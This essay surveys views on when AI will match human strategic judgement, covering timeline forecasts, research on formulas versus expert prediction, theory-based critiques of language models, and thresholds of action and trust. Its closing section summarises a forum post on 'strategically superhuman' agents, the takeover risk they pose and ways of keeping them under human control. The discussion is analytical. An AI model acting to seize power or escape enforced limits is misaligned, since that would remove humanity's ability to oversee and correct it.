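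The speed at which AI passes through the human range matters more for the next few years. The modellers estimated the taste slope from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on a variety of past measures. This is reasonable if taste behaves like the skills measured, but critics of the view deny that it does. The sample also probably favours skills with clear feedback, because people had to be able to score them.

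Forecasters are unsure how soon AI will be able to work without clear feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast includes estimates of how long AI would take to go from projects with clear instructions and automatic tests to similar projects with only a vague description. Someone else would still choose the projects. Lifland's median was six months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic's was three months, and two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined figure of about 18 months. Lifland's 80% interval ran from less than a month to almost four years. He and Jurkovic based their estimates partly on how much worse AI did on a set of research-engineering tasks when it could no longer make many attempts and keep the best. That difference is at most a rough guide to how AI would do without feedback.

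The model may also misrepresent how taste works inside a laboratory. It replaces human researchers as AI overtakes them, starting with the weakest, and averages the taste of everyone who remains. But a few senior people often choose the direction for hundreds of others. An AI with better taste than most of the staff but worse taste than those few would raise the average a good deal without much effect on the laboratory's most important decisions.

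Direct measurements of taste are only starting to appear. According to Halstead, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's model of July 2026, level with "expert humans" in research taste on tasks whose answers can be verified. Lifland raised his estimates partly because of this work, and Halstead concluded that human-level taste was closer than the group had thought. If the result holds up, it will be the best evidence so far that taste improves along with other abilities, since Anthropic had described taste as an area where humans had an advantage only a month before it released the model. However, many choices of research direction cannot be verified soon after they are made.

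*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by a researcher at METR, treats coding and taste as a single ability. This is the purest form of the view, because judgement has no separate threshold to reach. The model relies on fewer guesses, but it cannot show what would happen if coding improved much faster than taste. The note also criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes. Changing that one number can move the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

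### What the modellers forecast

The AI Futures Project gives its most precise dates for coding, the stage that requires the least judgement. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. Lifland's was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and made Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. In August the group said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Halstead, in his first forecast, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

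In response to the weakness METR identified, the August update adds two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue growth. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028.

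This method is less sensitive than the time horizon, but it depends on an uncertain starting point. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in April 2026, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. An earlier METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its sample made these figures too low. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months. The three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. The group admits that a subconscious bias towards its existing views may have influenced its estimates, although it tried to choose them without looking at the results first.

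Agreement about the automated coder is also weak evidence about the later stages, where taste determines the speed of progress. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he did not much trust the model's date for the automated coder, and that he trusted the model even less for the later stages. He thought disputes about how to model those stages mattered more than any evidence likely to appear within a year. He was also uneasy about a central guess in the December version, which matched a particular length of coding task to a particular level of skill at selecting experiments. According to the project, only some of the model's values are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

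All of the August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, without government intervention or other deliberate slowdowns. The forecasts will be too early if governments or companies hold development back.

### From AI research to other decisions

Even an accurate forecast of taste in AI research would not show when AI could choose markets, laws or films better than people. The AI Futures Project calls its step from AI research to general ability "very rough". Its working test for top-human-expert-dominating AI is whether a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Cotra's milestone of the same name is stricter, because it requires success at ambitious long-term goals in every field. The project's test could miss the most senior strategic jobs,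 which may be among the other 5% or not done remotely.

Supporters of this view can reply that better AI research would solve the problem. A superhuman AI researcher could look for training methods that teach judgement from fewer examples, or that let a system keep learning from its own work. Kokotajlo expects advances of this kind to follow soon after AI greatly speeds up AI research, and Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science. This is the strongest reason to think that judgement will eventually follow other abilities, because it holds even if today's methods are not good enough. However, someone, or some system, would still have to recognise when a new method has improved judgement, which takes years in many fields.

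AI research is unusually well suited to learning taste. A laboratory can run thousands of small experiments, see most of the results within days, and train its next model on which choices worked. The hospital-bed firm enters perhaps one new market every few years. Greenblatt observes that taste transfers poorly between fields, and the firm would be relying on judgement that a system had developed mostly on other problems. Anthropic makes a related point about medicine, saying that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". A very capable system might learn a great deal from studying every market entry on record, but most of those records describe what firms did, not the plans they rejected.

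## The view that human strategists set a low bar

If people are bad at strategy, an AI system doesn't need to be very capable to surpass them. On this view, a modest system that avoids common human mistakes could beat most strategists, so forecasters who wait for general human-level AI are setting the threshold too high. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and is older than language models.

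### Simple rules against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using the same facts about a person to make a prediction. An expert, such as a psychiatrist, can weigh the facts informally, or someone can put them into a fixed formula, which may be as simple as adding up test scores. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and concluded that formulas led to better decisions. In a later preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that the many studies since then had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way".

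Formulas typically have only a small advantage over experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Results in most of the other studies were probably close, since Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe formulas as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" experts across 136 comparisons.

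The gap is wider in hiring, which is closer to business strategy. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. It used comparisons in which the experts had at least as much information as the formula and also knew the jobs and organisations involved. The formulas' predictions of job performance correlated with later performance at 0.44 on average, against 0.28 for the experts' predictions (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The formulas thus accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8%. The difference was smaller for promotion, at 0.42 against 0.36, and almost zero for academic outcomes other than grades.

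Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts concerns the kind of events that governments and boards have to anticipate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites it for the finding that even seasoned experts often do no better than chance. This may be because the experts are poor forecasters or because nobody could have predicted the events, and a better system would help only in the first case. Ozzie Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, takes Tetlock's work to show that forecasting systems can do much better than most commentators, which would mean that at least some of the events were predictable.

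### Why experts lose to formulas

The main reason is that people weigh the same information differently from one case to the next. Suppose an assessor scores two candidates for a management job out of ten. Anna scores higher on both criteria, with 7 for leadership and 4 for administration against Ben's 6 and 3. But if the assessor puts 80% of the weight on administration when judging Anna and 80% on leadership when judging Ben, Anna's total is 4.6 and Ben's is 5.4, a ranking that no formula with fixed positive weights could produce.

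Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested how much this matters by replacing the experts' weights with random ones. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs, in one sample from a financial company and two from a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel drew seven random positive weights, used them to add up the seven ratings for every candidate in a sample, and compared the totals with supervisors' ratings of job performance. They did this 10,000 times for each sample. The random weights predicted the supervisors' ratings better than the experts did in 77% of the draws for the financial company and in every draw for the retailer.

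A second run of the simulation used new weights for every candidate, which removed the consistency. The average correlation fell by about half, to roughly the level the experts had reached at the retailer.

| How the seven ratings were combined | Financial company | Retailer, 1980–88 | Retailer, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
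| Random weights, the same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Expert judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, redrawn for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The best-fitting weights would do slightly worse on new candidates, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same ones. The random weights also benefited from human knowledge. They were always positive, which assumes that each quality is good for performance, and they were applied to the assessors' own seven ratings. The experts rated separate qualities well but combined the ratings poorly.

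Psychologists analyse this with the lens model, which divides an expert's accuracy into parts:

*A* = *G* × *E* × *S* + *C* × √((1 − *E*²)(1 − *S*²))

*A* is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes. *E* is how well the best formula predicts the outcomes from the cues, *G* is how closely the expert's usual weighting matches that formula, and *S* is how consistently the expert applies that weighting. *C* is the value of anything the expert knows that the formula leaves out. According to Kuncel and colleagues, *C* is typically zero or very small. When it is zero, *A* equals *G* × *E* × *S*, which can never exceed *E*.

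Suppose *E* is 0.44, as for job performance, and an expert has a *G* of 0.9 and an *S* of 0.7. The expert's accuracy is 0.28. With the same weighting and perfect consistency, it would be 0.40. This explains why researchers have repeatedly found that a formula copying an expert's own average weights makes better predictions than the expert.

### Gooen's case for AI strategists

Gooen, who builds decision-analysis tools at the research organisation QURI, argues that developers could produce capable "AI intellectuals" with technology that existed in early 2025. These would answer questions such as which public companies should fire their chief executives, or which systems of government do most for economic development. Much of the argument relies on examples and analogies, because he describes his essay as a collection of thoughts and leaves hard data for later.

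He begins with the analysts his community trusts most, such as the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz and the top forecasters. They work mainly from public information, and their advantage is careful analysis, which he thinks AI could replicate. The examples support his point about these analysts, but it applies less well to company directors, who have unpublished knowledge of their customers and staff.

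Gooen also thinks business leaders are easier to beat than their status suggests. He estimates that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, and infers that companies selected them for a combination of many skills, not for exceptional strategic insight. The inference is plausible. Suppose companies promote people on the sum of five equally important and unrelated skills, one of which is strategy. Someone at the 99.9th percentile overall would, on average, be at only about the 92nd percentile in strategy, which is well short of the best strategist available but still much better than a typical manager.

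His best direct evidence comes from developing Squiggle AI at QURI to automate decision analysis, where he was impressed by how much basic prompting and software tools improved the results of language models. He also mentions early successes in AI forecasting and online research, and sees no clear reason why strategy should be fundamentally harder to automate than software engineering or medical diagnosis. However, the Squiggle AI evidence is one developer's experience with his own product, and producing an analysis is only part of deciding what to commit to.

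Gooen bases his view of the pace of progress on an analogy with self-driving cars, where driver assistance was useful long before full autonomy. He expects AI strategists to be mediocre at first, and to need perhaps three years to become capable and trusted even if transformative AI is only five years away. He offers no data for this, and AI has sometimes improved much faster, as Claude did on open-ended coding tasks. The analogy is better evidence that organisations will be slow to trust AI than that AI will be slow to improve.

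Gooen also claims that a system twice as good as top human intellectuals would not necessarily cause a technological takeoff, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. He does not define how this would be measured. His reasons are that people would take time to trust the system, and that it might be excellent at setting priorities for AI safety research but unable to do the technical work. The second reason looks weaker in late 2026, because AI has so far improved faster at coding than at judgement. A system with exceptional judgement would probably arrive when other AI systems could already carry out many of its ideas.

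He also thinks better strategy is worth less than people assume. He guesses that improving a company's big-picture strategy by 20% might raise profits by only 0.5%, since success also depends on execution and on advantages such as a monopoly. In his view, conventional wisdom is often decent, and bad decisions tend to come more from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than from a lack of intelligence. This makes the low bar less useful to an AI adviser, because managers who already ignore a colleague's correct recommendation could also ignore it when it comes from an AI.

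### What language models could add

A formula needs someone to turn a business plan into scores, whereas a language model can read the plan. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that such models might predict business outcomes better than people because of their computing capacity, breadth of information and consistency.

People simplify complicated decisions, but a language model can take thousands of features into account without getting tired. In an earlier study that Csaszar and colleagues cite, MBA students who considered more factors were better at predicting which ventures would succeed. But they also cite an experiment in which using a language model changed how broadly people thought about a strategic decision without necessarily making their predictions more accurate.

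Language models also learn from text about far more companies and markets than any manager could know. Direct experience can even be a disadvantage. Csaszar and colleagues report that entrepreneurs' experience of carrying out projects made them worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market. However, published text leaves out much of what happens inside companies.

The research on hiring gives consistency the most support. Csaszar and colleagues expect language models to give highly consistent answers if the instructions are fixed and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is low. A formula is even more reliable because its result does not depend on how someone words the question. In the tournament Csaszar and colleagues ran, where the best models predicted crowdfunding results better than the human participants did, they presented each pair of ventures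 in both orders in case the order affected the answer.

A model can also be consistently wrong. Csaszar and colleagues warn that language models may reproduce distortions in their training data, replacing errors that vary from person to person with systematic ones. Averaging several managers' views cancels out some of their individual errors, but averaging the answers of many copies of one model does not remove an error they all share.

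### Where the comparison with strategy breaks down

In the hiring studies, experts judged many similar candidates on qualities that someone had already chosen. The hospital-bed firm has few past market entries to go by, but it could use equal weights, which require no data. Kuncel and colleagues also suggest that small organisations can take weights from published research or a panel of experts. Choosing the cues is harder. A formula for ranking countries might add up hospital spending, the number of beds and the weakness of local competitors. It would leave out the shift to renting that the head of sales noticed, and it could rank only the countries that someone had put on the list.

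Meehl used the term "broken-leg cue" for a rare fact that overrides everything else. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but it will be wrong this Friday if he has just broken his leg. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can spot such facts, but argue that they still do worse than formulas overall because the facts are rare and people see exceptions where there are none. This argument is weaker for strategy, where one real exception can decide a firm's largest commitment in years and there may be no other decisions to average it against.

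Also, a formula can work despite badly chosen weights only while each cue keeps predicting in the same direction. Kuncel and colleagues know of no case in the hiring literature where a cue changed from good to bad. In a market, this could easily happen. A large sales force is an advantage to a firm that sells beds, but may become an expensive burden if its customers switch to renting.

Even where the comparison holds, beating the average expert does not imply beating the best one. Yu and Kuncel pooled the judgements of 23 to 30 assessors in each sample and had too few cases from each assessor to measure them individually, so some may have outperformed the random weights. Part of the apparent inconsistency may also have come from assessors who each judged consistently but by different standards. Organisations can also improve their experts' judgements cheaply, and Yu and Kuncel recommend averaging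 several experts' ratings or putting an expert's own chosen weights into a formula. An AI system that beats a typical manager might still lose to managers who use these methods, and evidence about average experts gives little support to Gooen's hope of surpassing the best.

Readers of Gooen's essay doubted that anyone could test such a system well enough to rely on it. He replied that people should be equally suspicious of human strategists, and that he expects most of them would refuse to be tested. This is a fair criticism of the strategists, but it gives a board no reason to trust the AI. He also suggested recording a strategy now, having a highly trusted AI rate it in ten years, and asking today's forecasting systems to predict the rating. That rating would still be a judgement of the strategy rather than a record of its results.

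Another commenter worried that strategic ability might be the last capability AI needs to take over the world, and preferred more passive systems. Gooen called this picture "too clean". He expects strategic skill to improve gradually and bring limited gains, so that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become about 5% more effective each year. He also proposed that developers keep such systems slow and expensive, and give them little power to act.

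Gooen expects many people to ignore good AI advice for some time, and the history of formulas in hiring supports him. In 2020, 66 years after Meehl's book, Yu and Kuncel reported that employers had long preferred expert judgement, and that people called mechanical methods impersonal, unfair and even unethical. Yu and Kuncel were themselves reluctant to recommend replacing the experts completely, although simply adding up the scores had predicted performance better than the experts did in all three of their samples.

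## The view that prediction from past data cannot yield strategy

Yu and Kuncel's random weights beat the psychologists only because someone had already chosen seven qualities worth rating. Some strategy scholars think that choosing what to look at is the central part of strategy, and that a system trained on past data cannot do it. If they are right, more computing power will not bring AI to the threshold, however low human performance sets it, because AI lacks an ability that computing power cannot supply.

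### Felin and Holweg's argument

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, set out the case at length. It has four steps.

1. A language model learns which words tend to go together in existing text, and its output recombines those patterns.
2. The most valuable strategies rest on beliefs that existing evidence does not yet support and may even contradict.
3. To find out whether such a belief is right, people need a theory of cause and effect that tells them which new data to create.
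4. A system that predicts from past data has no such theory, so it cannot do this part of strategy.

Felin and Holweg illustrate the first step, in an early version of the paper, with an imagined language model in 1633 trained on everything written up to then. Asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, the model would call it a fringe view, because nearly all its texts put the Earth at the centre. Copernicus had published the same idea in 1543, but the model could not distinguish his theory from the astrology of Tycho Brahe, another eminent astronomer. They think that a language model gets things right only because true claims appear in its training text more often than false ones.

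How often a claim appears in the training data does affect a model's answers, but the argument overstates this effect. Developers can reduce errors such as the popular myth that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand by training a model on human ratings of its answers. The thought experiment also sets a test that most scholars in 1633 would have failed, since the scientific consensus was against Galileo.

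In the debate published alongside *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Felin suggests a real version of the test. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models called Ranke-4B on historical books and newspapers, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Anyone could ask such a model to judge ideas that later proved correct. But if "4B" means four billion parameters, the models are small by current standards, and a failure might reflect their size.

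The second and third steps rest on the history of powered flight. Around 1900 the evidence seemed to rule it out. The scientist Joseph LeConte had observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, Lord Kelvin had called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, and Otto Lilienthal had died in 1896 while attempting to fly. Wilbur Wright nonetheless described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

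The Wright brothers studied why earlier machines had failed and concluded that they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. They used this theory to decide what to measure. LeConte had compared the weights of birds, whereas the brothers watched how birds position their wings when they turn. They also built a wind tunnel and tested wings of different shapes, which gave them data nobody had before and showed that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. Psychologists usually treat a belief that goes beyond the evidence as a bias, but Felin and Holweg think it can also be the start of new knowledge.

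Competition gives firms a further reason to look for such beliefs. Suppose a small rental company would be worth €10 million to the hospital-bed firm if hospitals switch from buying beds to renting them, and nothing otherwise. If every bidder can see from the data that hospitals will switch, the price rises to about €10 million and the buyer gains almost nothing. If the other bidders put the chance at 10%, the price is nearer €1 million, and a firm that correctly works out why hospitals will switch gains about €9 million. *Theory-Based Decisions*, an introduction to this school of thought, describes differences in belief as the raw material for new options. The reasoning is weaker outside competitive markets, because a government can benefit from choosing a good railway route even if everyone else already agrees that it is good.

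Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the example knowing how it ended, and that it is hard to know in advance whether an idea is delusional or ahead of its time. This seriously weakens the argument. Lilienthal and Samuel Langley also believed in flight, and both failed, Langley only nine days before the Wrights succeeded. A society may benefit when many people back unlikely ideas, but a board has to choose one, and strong belief does not help it choose the right one.

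The third step also overstates how strongly someone must believe in an idea before testing it. Suppose a forecasting system gives renting a 5% chance of success at the hospital-bed firm. Success would be worth €10 million, and a trial with one hospital would cost €200,000 and show whether renting works. A 5% chance of €10 million is worth €500,000, which leaves an expected gain of €300,000 after paying for the trial. The system should therefore recommend the trial even though it expects renting to fail. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, which makes it hard to separate the likelihood of success from its value.

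But someone has to think of renting before any system can assign it a probability. The argument is strongest as a claim about where new hypotheses come from.

### Four levels of causal reasoning

*Can AI Do Strategy?* divides the reasoning that strategy requires into four levels. The first three come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished observing that things go together, predicting the effect of an action, and working out what would happen under an alternative. The paper adds a fourth level for strategy, which is building a new causal model.

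| Level | Question | Business example | What AI contributes | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting | What will happen if this continues? | Hiring staff to match projected sales | Finds patterns and makes forecasts | Decide what to forecast and how to respond |
| 2. Intervention | What happens if we do this? | Putting floss next to toothpaste in a shop | Estimates effects and supports experiments | Set goals, propose actions and weigh trade-offs |
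| 3. Counterfactual extrapolation | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Apple designing its own laptop chips after doing so for phones | Finds analogies and explores scenarios | Judge whether the analogy holds |
| 4. New causal models | What would make this outcome possible? | Sam Walton arranging Walmart's stores to solve a supply problem | Recombines ideas and tests assumptions | Define the problem and commit to a solution |

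As with DoorDash's coupons, a pattern in past sales does not show what an action would cause. Customers who buy toothpaste may be likely to buy floss too, but moving the floss next to the toothpaste will not increase sales if the same careful people buy both wherever the products are shelved. The shop could measure the effect by moving the floss in half its branches, chosen at random. It would not need a theory of why customers behave as they do, so even at this level good causal knowledge does not always depend on the kind of theory Felin and Holweg have in mind.

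At the third level, Apple had already seen that designing its own chips improved its phones, and had to judge whether doing so would also improve its laptops. In the same special issue, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models on finding analogies for business problems. People often missed valid analogies but rarely accepted bad ones, while the models missed few but also proposed many that sounded coherent and did not fit. A strategist using a good model might therefore do better than either alone, if the strategist can reject the bad suggestions.

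At the fourth level there is no earlier case to copy. The essay treats framing problems and developing theories to solve them as distinctly human, though it often qualifies this with phrases like "at present". The evidence for this claim is thin. The essay notes that it may take years to find out whether a fourth-level strategy works, and that nobody learns whether an untried strategy would have worked.

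McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models. According to the special issue's editors, he distinguishes three kinds of intelligence. Associative intelligence finds patterns in large amounts of information and matches the first level. Causal intelligence models mechanisms and how the effects of an action spread, which matches the second. Interventional intelligence constructs and compares possible futures, and roughly covers the third and fourth. The editors consider current AI very good at associative intelligence, limited at causal and weakest at interventional.

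The computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks the difficulty starts earlier, with deciding what the problem is. According to the editors, she thinks AI is unlikely to replace strategists when someone has to bring context, goals and values to that decision, especially in an uncertain market with active rivals. At the hospital-bed firm, whether renting is a problem or an opportunity depends partly on how much debt the owners will accept to finance beds the firm no longer sells. Neither an AI system nor a new chief executive could work this out from market data, and the executive would have to ask the owners. AI's apparent lack of ability may therefore be partly a lack of information.

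### Abilities that AI researchers think are missing

Some AI researchers also think today's systems lack something important, but they mostly describe it as an engineering problem. One possible gap is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while language models around the time of their paper learned from some 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 350,000 times as many. They acknowledge that the comparison leaves out everything the child sees and touches. Still, a system that needs many examples is at a disadvantage in strategy, where a firm may find only a handful of comparable cases.

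A trained model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its instructions, which reduces this disadvantage. McBride accepts that models do this well for familiar kinds of problems but finds that they become unreliable when a problem looks different from their training data.

Another candidate is continual learning, or retaining what one learns on the job. A trained model can consult notes about last month's work, but its network stays the same until the developer trains it again. McBride points out that much strategic knowledge is never written down, such as a chief executive's sense that a market is shifting. A firm could record more of its meetings and give the system access, but the recordings would still miss what people know but can't put into words. Kokotajlo expects AI research to produce systems that keep learning, so in his view this limitation is temporary.

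Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2022 for systems with a better world model, an internal representation of how things work that lets them anticipate the effects of actions. His proposed design, JEPA, predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the exact words, and is meant to learn the structure of a situation and use it to plan. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, has proposed dividing a network into specialised modules that can recombine in new situations. McBride presents both proposals as attempts to fix poor causal reasoning and performance on unfamiliar problems, and expects AI companies to adopt them quickly if they work.

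Felin holds that AI is backward-looking "by construction", so a forecaster who agreed with him would not expect it to reach the threshold at any date. McBride's position is less permanent. He says that language models "in their current architecture" will never make strategic breakthroughs, which leaves room for a different architecture to do so. A forecaster who agreed with him would have to estimate when a new design will arrive.

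McBride's evidence comes largely from tests of how much models depend on familiar material. In a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues, models could decode a message in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, a shift common in online puzzles, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places. They recalled famous people's birthdays 99% of the time and obscure people's about 23% of the time. The first result suggests that the models were imitating examples without having learned the rule.

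These results are old, however, and the paper's benchmark evidence ends in 2025. Some of that evidence also shows rapid improvement. McBride reports that models scored about 45% in 2020 and 72% in 2025 on a test of explaining puzzling observations, against 96% for people. The gap more than halved in five years, which would be surprising if the architecture set a fixed limit near the 2020 score.

### Whether AI systems are confined to past data

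Felin and Holweg mainly describe models that learn to predict the next word, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and learns from the rewards it receives for those that succeed. These attempts are new data, and some may succeed in ways that no person has written down. With tools, a model that cannot shift letters reliably can write a short program to do it, and one with access to an online shop can change a price, observe how customers respond and revise its conclusions.

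Such a system can create data, much as the Wrights did with their wind tunnel. The first step of Felin and Holweg's argument may still describe the network at the centre of the system, but it no longer describes the whole system. Their argument then depends on whether the system can choose the right experiment. Reinforcement learning helps most when trials are quick and a computer can score them, but the hospital-bed firm might wait a year to learn whether one hospital likes renting.

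McBride uses the iPhone to illustrate what choosing involves. In 2007 Apple rejected five common assumptions about phones at once: that they needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a cut-down operating system, a plastic screen and, for a premium model, a fast 3G connection. McBride thinks a language model from 2006 would have suggested something like an improved BlackBerry. He says a user could tell the model to reject conventional wisdom but would not know which parts to reject.

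A computer that can consider every combination does not need that knowledge in advance. Five assumptions that a designer can keep or reject give only 32 possible phones, and one of them is the iPhone. But someone would first have to list the right five, and 20 assumptions would give more than a million combinations. In his contribution to the debate, Felipe Csaszar argues that AI can make up for imperfect judgement by searching on this scale, as chess and Go programs do when they roughly evaluate each position and search through a huge number of moves.

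The comparison with games supports Csaszar's argument only if the rough evaluation is good enough. In 2006 no quick test could have shown that millions of people would accept typing on glass. Apple kept an early prototype with a hardware keyboard in case the touchscreen failed, and Microsoft's chief executive laughed at the finished iPhone. Coming up with the idea may have been easier than recognising that it was good, and experienced people also struggled to recognise it.

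Mathematics provides a cleaner test of whether AI can produce new knowledge. McBride notes that AI systems reached gold-medal level on Olympiad problems in 2025, but attributes much of their success to recombining familiar patterns. Olympiad problems have known solutions, but when an AI system proves a theorem that nobody has proved before, it cannot be restating what people have written. Such a proof counts against the claim that these systems cannot go beyond their training data. A sceptic can reply that the proof combines known techniques, but so do many human proofs, and if recombination can produce new theorems, it might also produce new strategies.

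A new theorem is weaker evidence about the second and third steps of the argument. Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for events, and software can do so quickly if the proof is in a suitable form. Often a person has also chosen the question. An AI system would come closer to fourth-level strategy if it introduced a new concept or research programme that mathematicians later found worth pursuing. Even that would not test how it deals with rivals, customers or the consequences of being wrong.

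### Whether good strategy needs a causal theory

*Can AI Do Strategy?* has co-authors who do not agree on a single answer to Felin and Holweg. They include Csaszar, who thinks AI can do strategy if scholars find ways to score it, and Todd Zenger, who developed the theory-based view with Felin. The essay leaves open whether AI will improve at strategy by learning to reason causally or by some other route, which is why it separates delegation from capability.

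Speech recognition and game playing improved when engineers optimised a measurable score instead of copying human reasoning, which gives some support to taking the same approach to strategy. The essay quotes a remark attributed to Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech laboratory: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up". Csaszar adds that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and that people, too, learn only from past experience.

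Strategy differs from speech recognition in that other people respond to it. A system might learn from past sales that discounts attract customers, and then give bad advice once rivals start matching every discount. A system that understood why rivals cut prices would be more likely to predict this. The editors accept that a causal model may be essential for coping with such changes, even when a system can make a good recommendation on a narrow task without one.

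Csaszar's evidence that AI can already compete is a 2024 study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model higher, on average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. But the study measures only how investors react to a plan. Investors who share conventional assumptions may rate a conventional plan highly, which is the kind of success Felin and McBride would expect.

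A 2022 study by Blohm and colleagues, which McBride cites, is more favourable to the sceptics. Machine-learning algorithms matched or outperformed private start-up investors on average, but systematically missed the extreme winners. If the same pattern holds for today's language models, which the study did not test, AI could still surpass people at choosing among many ordinary projects, where the average matters most. It would do worse in venture investing, where one exceptional company can earn more than all the others together.

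## The view that the threshold lies in acting and being trusted

On this view, good judgement changes little until a system can act on it or people give the system the right to decide. A venture fund whose AI system could spot exceptional companies would gain nothing until the fund invested in the system's picks. Forecasters who track only the quality of a system's advice might expect large effects too early, or overlook a system with ordinary judgement that someone has allowed to act.

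Suppose the board of the hospital-bed firm chooses between two options 100 times, and its AI adviser disagrees with it in 28 cases. The adviser is right in 20 of those and the board in 8. If the board always followed the adviser, it would make 12 more good decisions. If it followed the adviser in a random quarter of the disagreements, it would make about 3 more. To gain all 20, it would have to know when the adviser was right, which would take good judgement of its own.

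Carrying out a strategy also requires abilities that choosing one does not. Csaszar and colleagues quote Sam Altman asking in 2025 what would have to happen for an AI chief executive to run OpenAI much better than he does. Much of a chief executive's work is persuading staff, negotiating with partners and changing course when a plan goes wrong. Mari Sako, who contributed to the debate published alongside *Can AI Do Strategy?*, compares strategy with professional work, which she divides into diagnosis, inference and treatment. She thinks AI may increasingly help with diagnosis and parts of inference. She thinks treatment, which means settling on a decision that fits the circumstances and carrying it out, is the hardest to automate.

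### Agents that outperform the best human groups

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by a user called benwr, proposes a threshold based on action. Forecasters, it argues, should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are AI systems better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Among people, the relevant skills belong to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include at least three components:

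- modelling and predicting the world in some broad field, especially the behaviour of individuals and groups
- social skills, such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plans as circumstances change.

This sets a higher human bar than Cotra's top-human-expert-dominating AI, which has to beat only the best individual, but covers a narrower range of abilities, because an agent that cannot solve a Rubik's cube, for example, can pay or persuade someone who can. AI might therefore reach this threshold before it reaches AGI. It might also learn to improve itself very quickly without reaching the threshold, because fast AI research would give it little chance to learn from dealing with people in real time, though benwr, who mentions this possibility, does not find it plausible.

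The post's main claim is that existential risks from AI agents, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, will come no sooner than agents with human-level strategic ability, and will probably follow soon after. People could then stay in control either by building agents whose goals are compatible with human interests, or by measuring the agents' capabilities accurately and enforcing limits on them. A later commenter suggested building agents that know they are uncertain about what people want, and so ask permission and defer to human control. This may be a version of benwr's first option, since such agents arguably have compatible goals already.

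Another commenter asked whether the human groups in the comparison have help from AI. If they do, the threshold rises whenever AI improves, and even very powerful agents might never cross it. Without that help, an agent could cross the threshold and still lose to people who use AI, so crossing it would not necessarily be dangerous. benwr was content for the threshold to move, because human strategic ability changes anyway. Crowdfunding, for example, let people coordinate in new ways.

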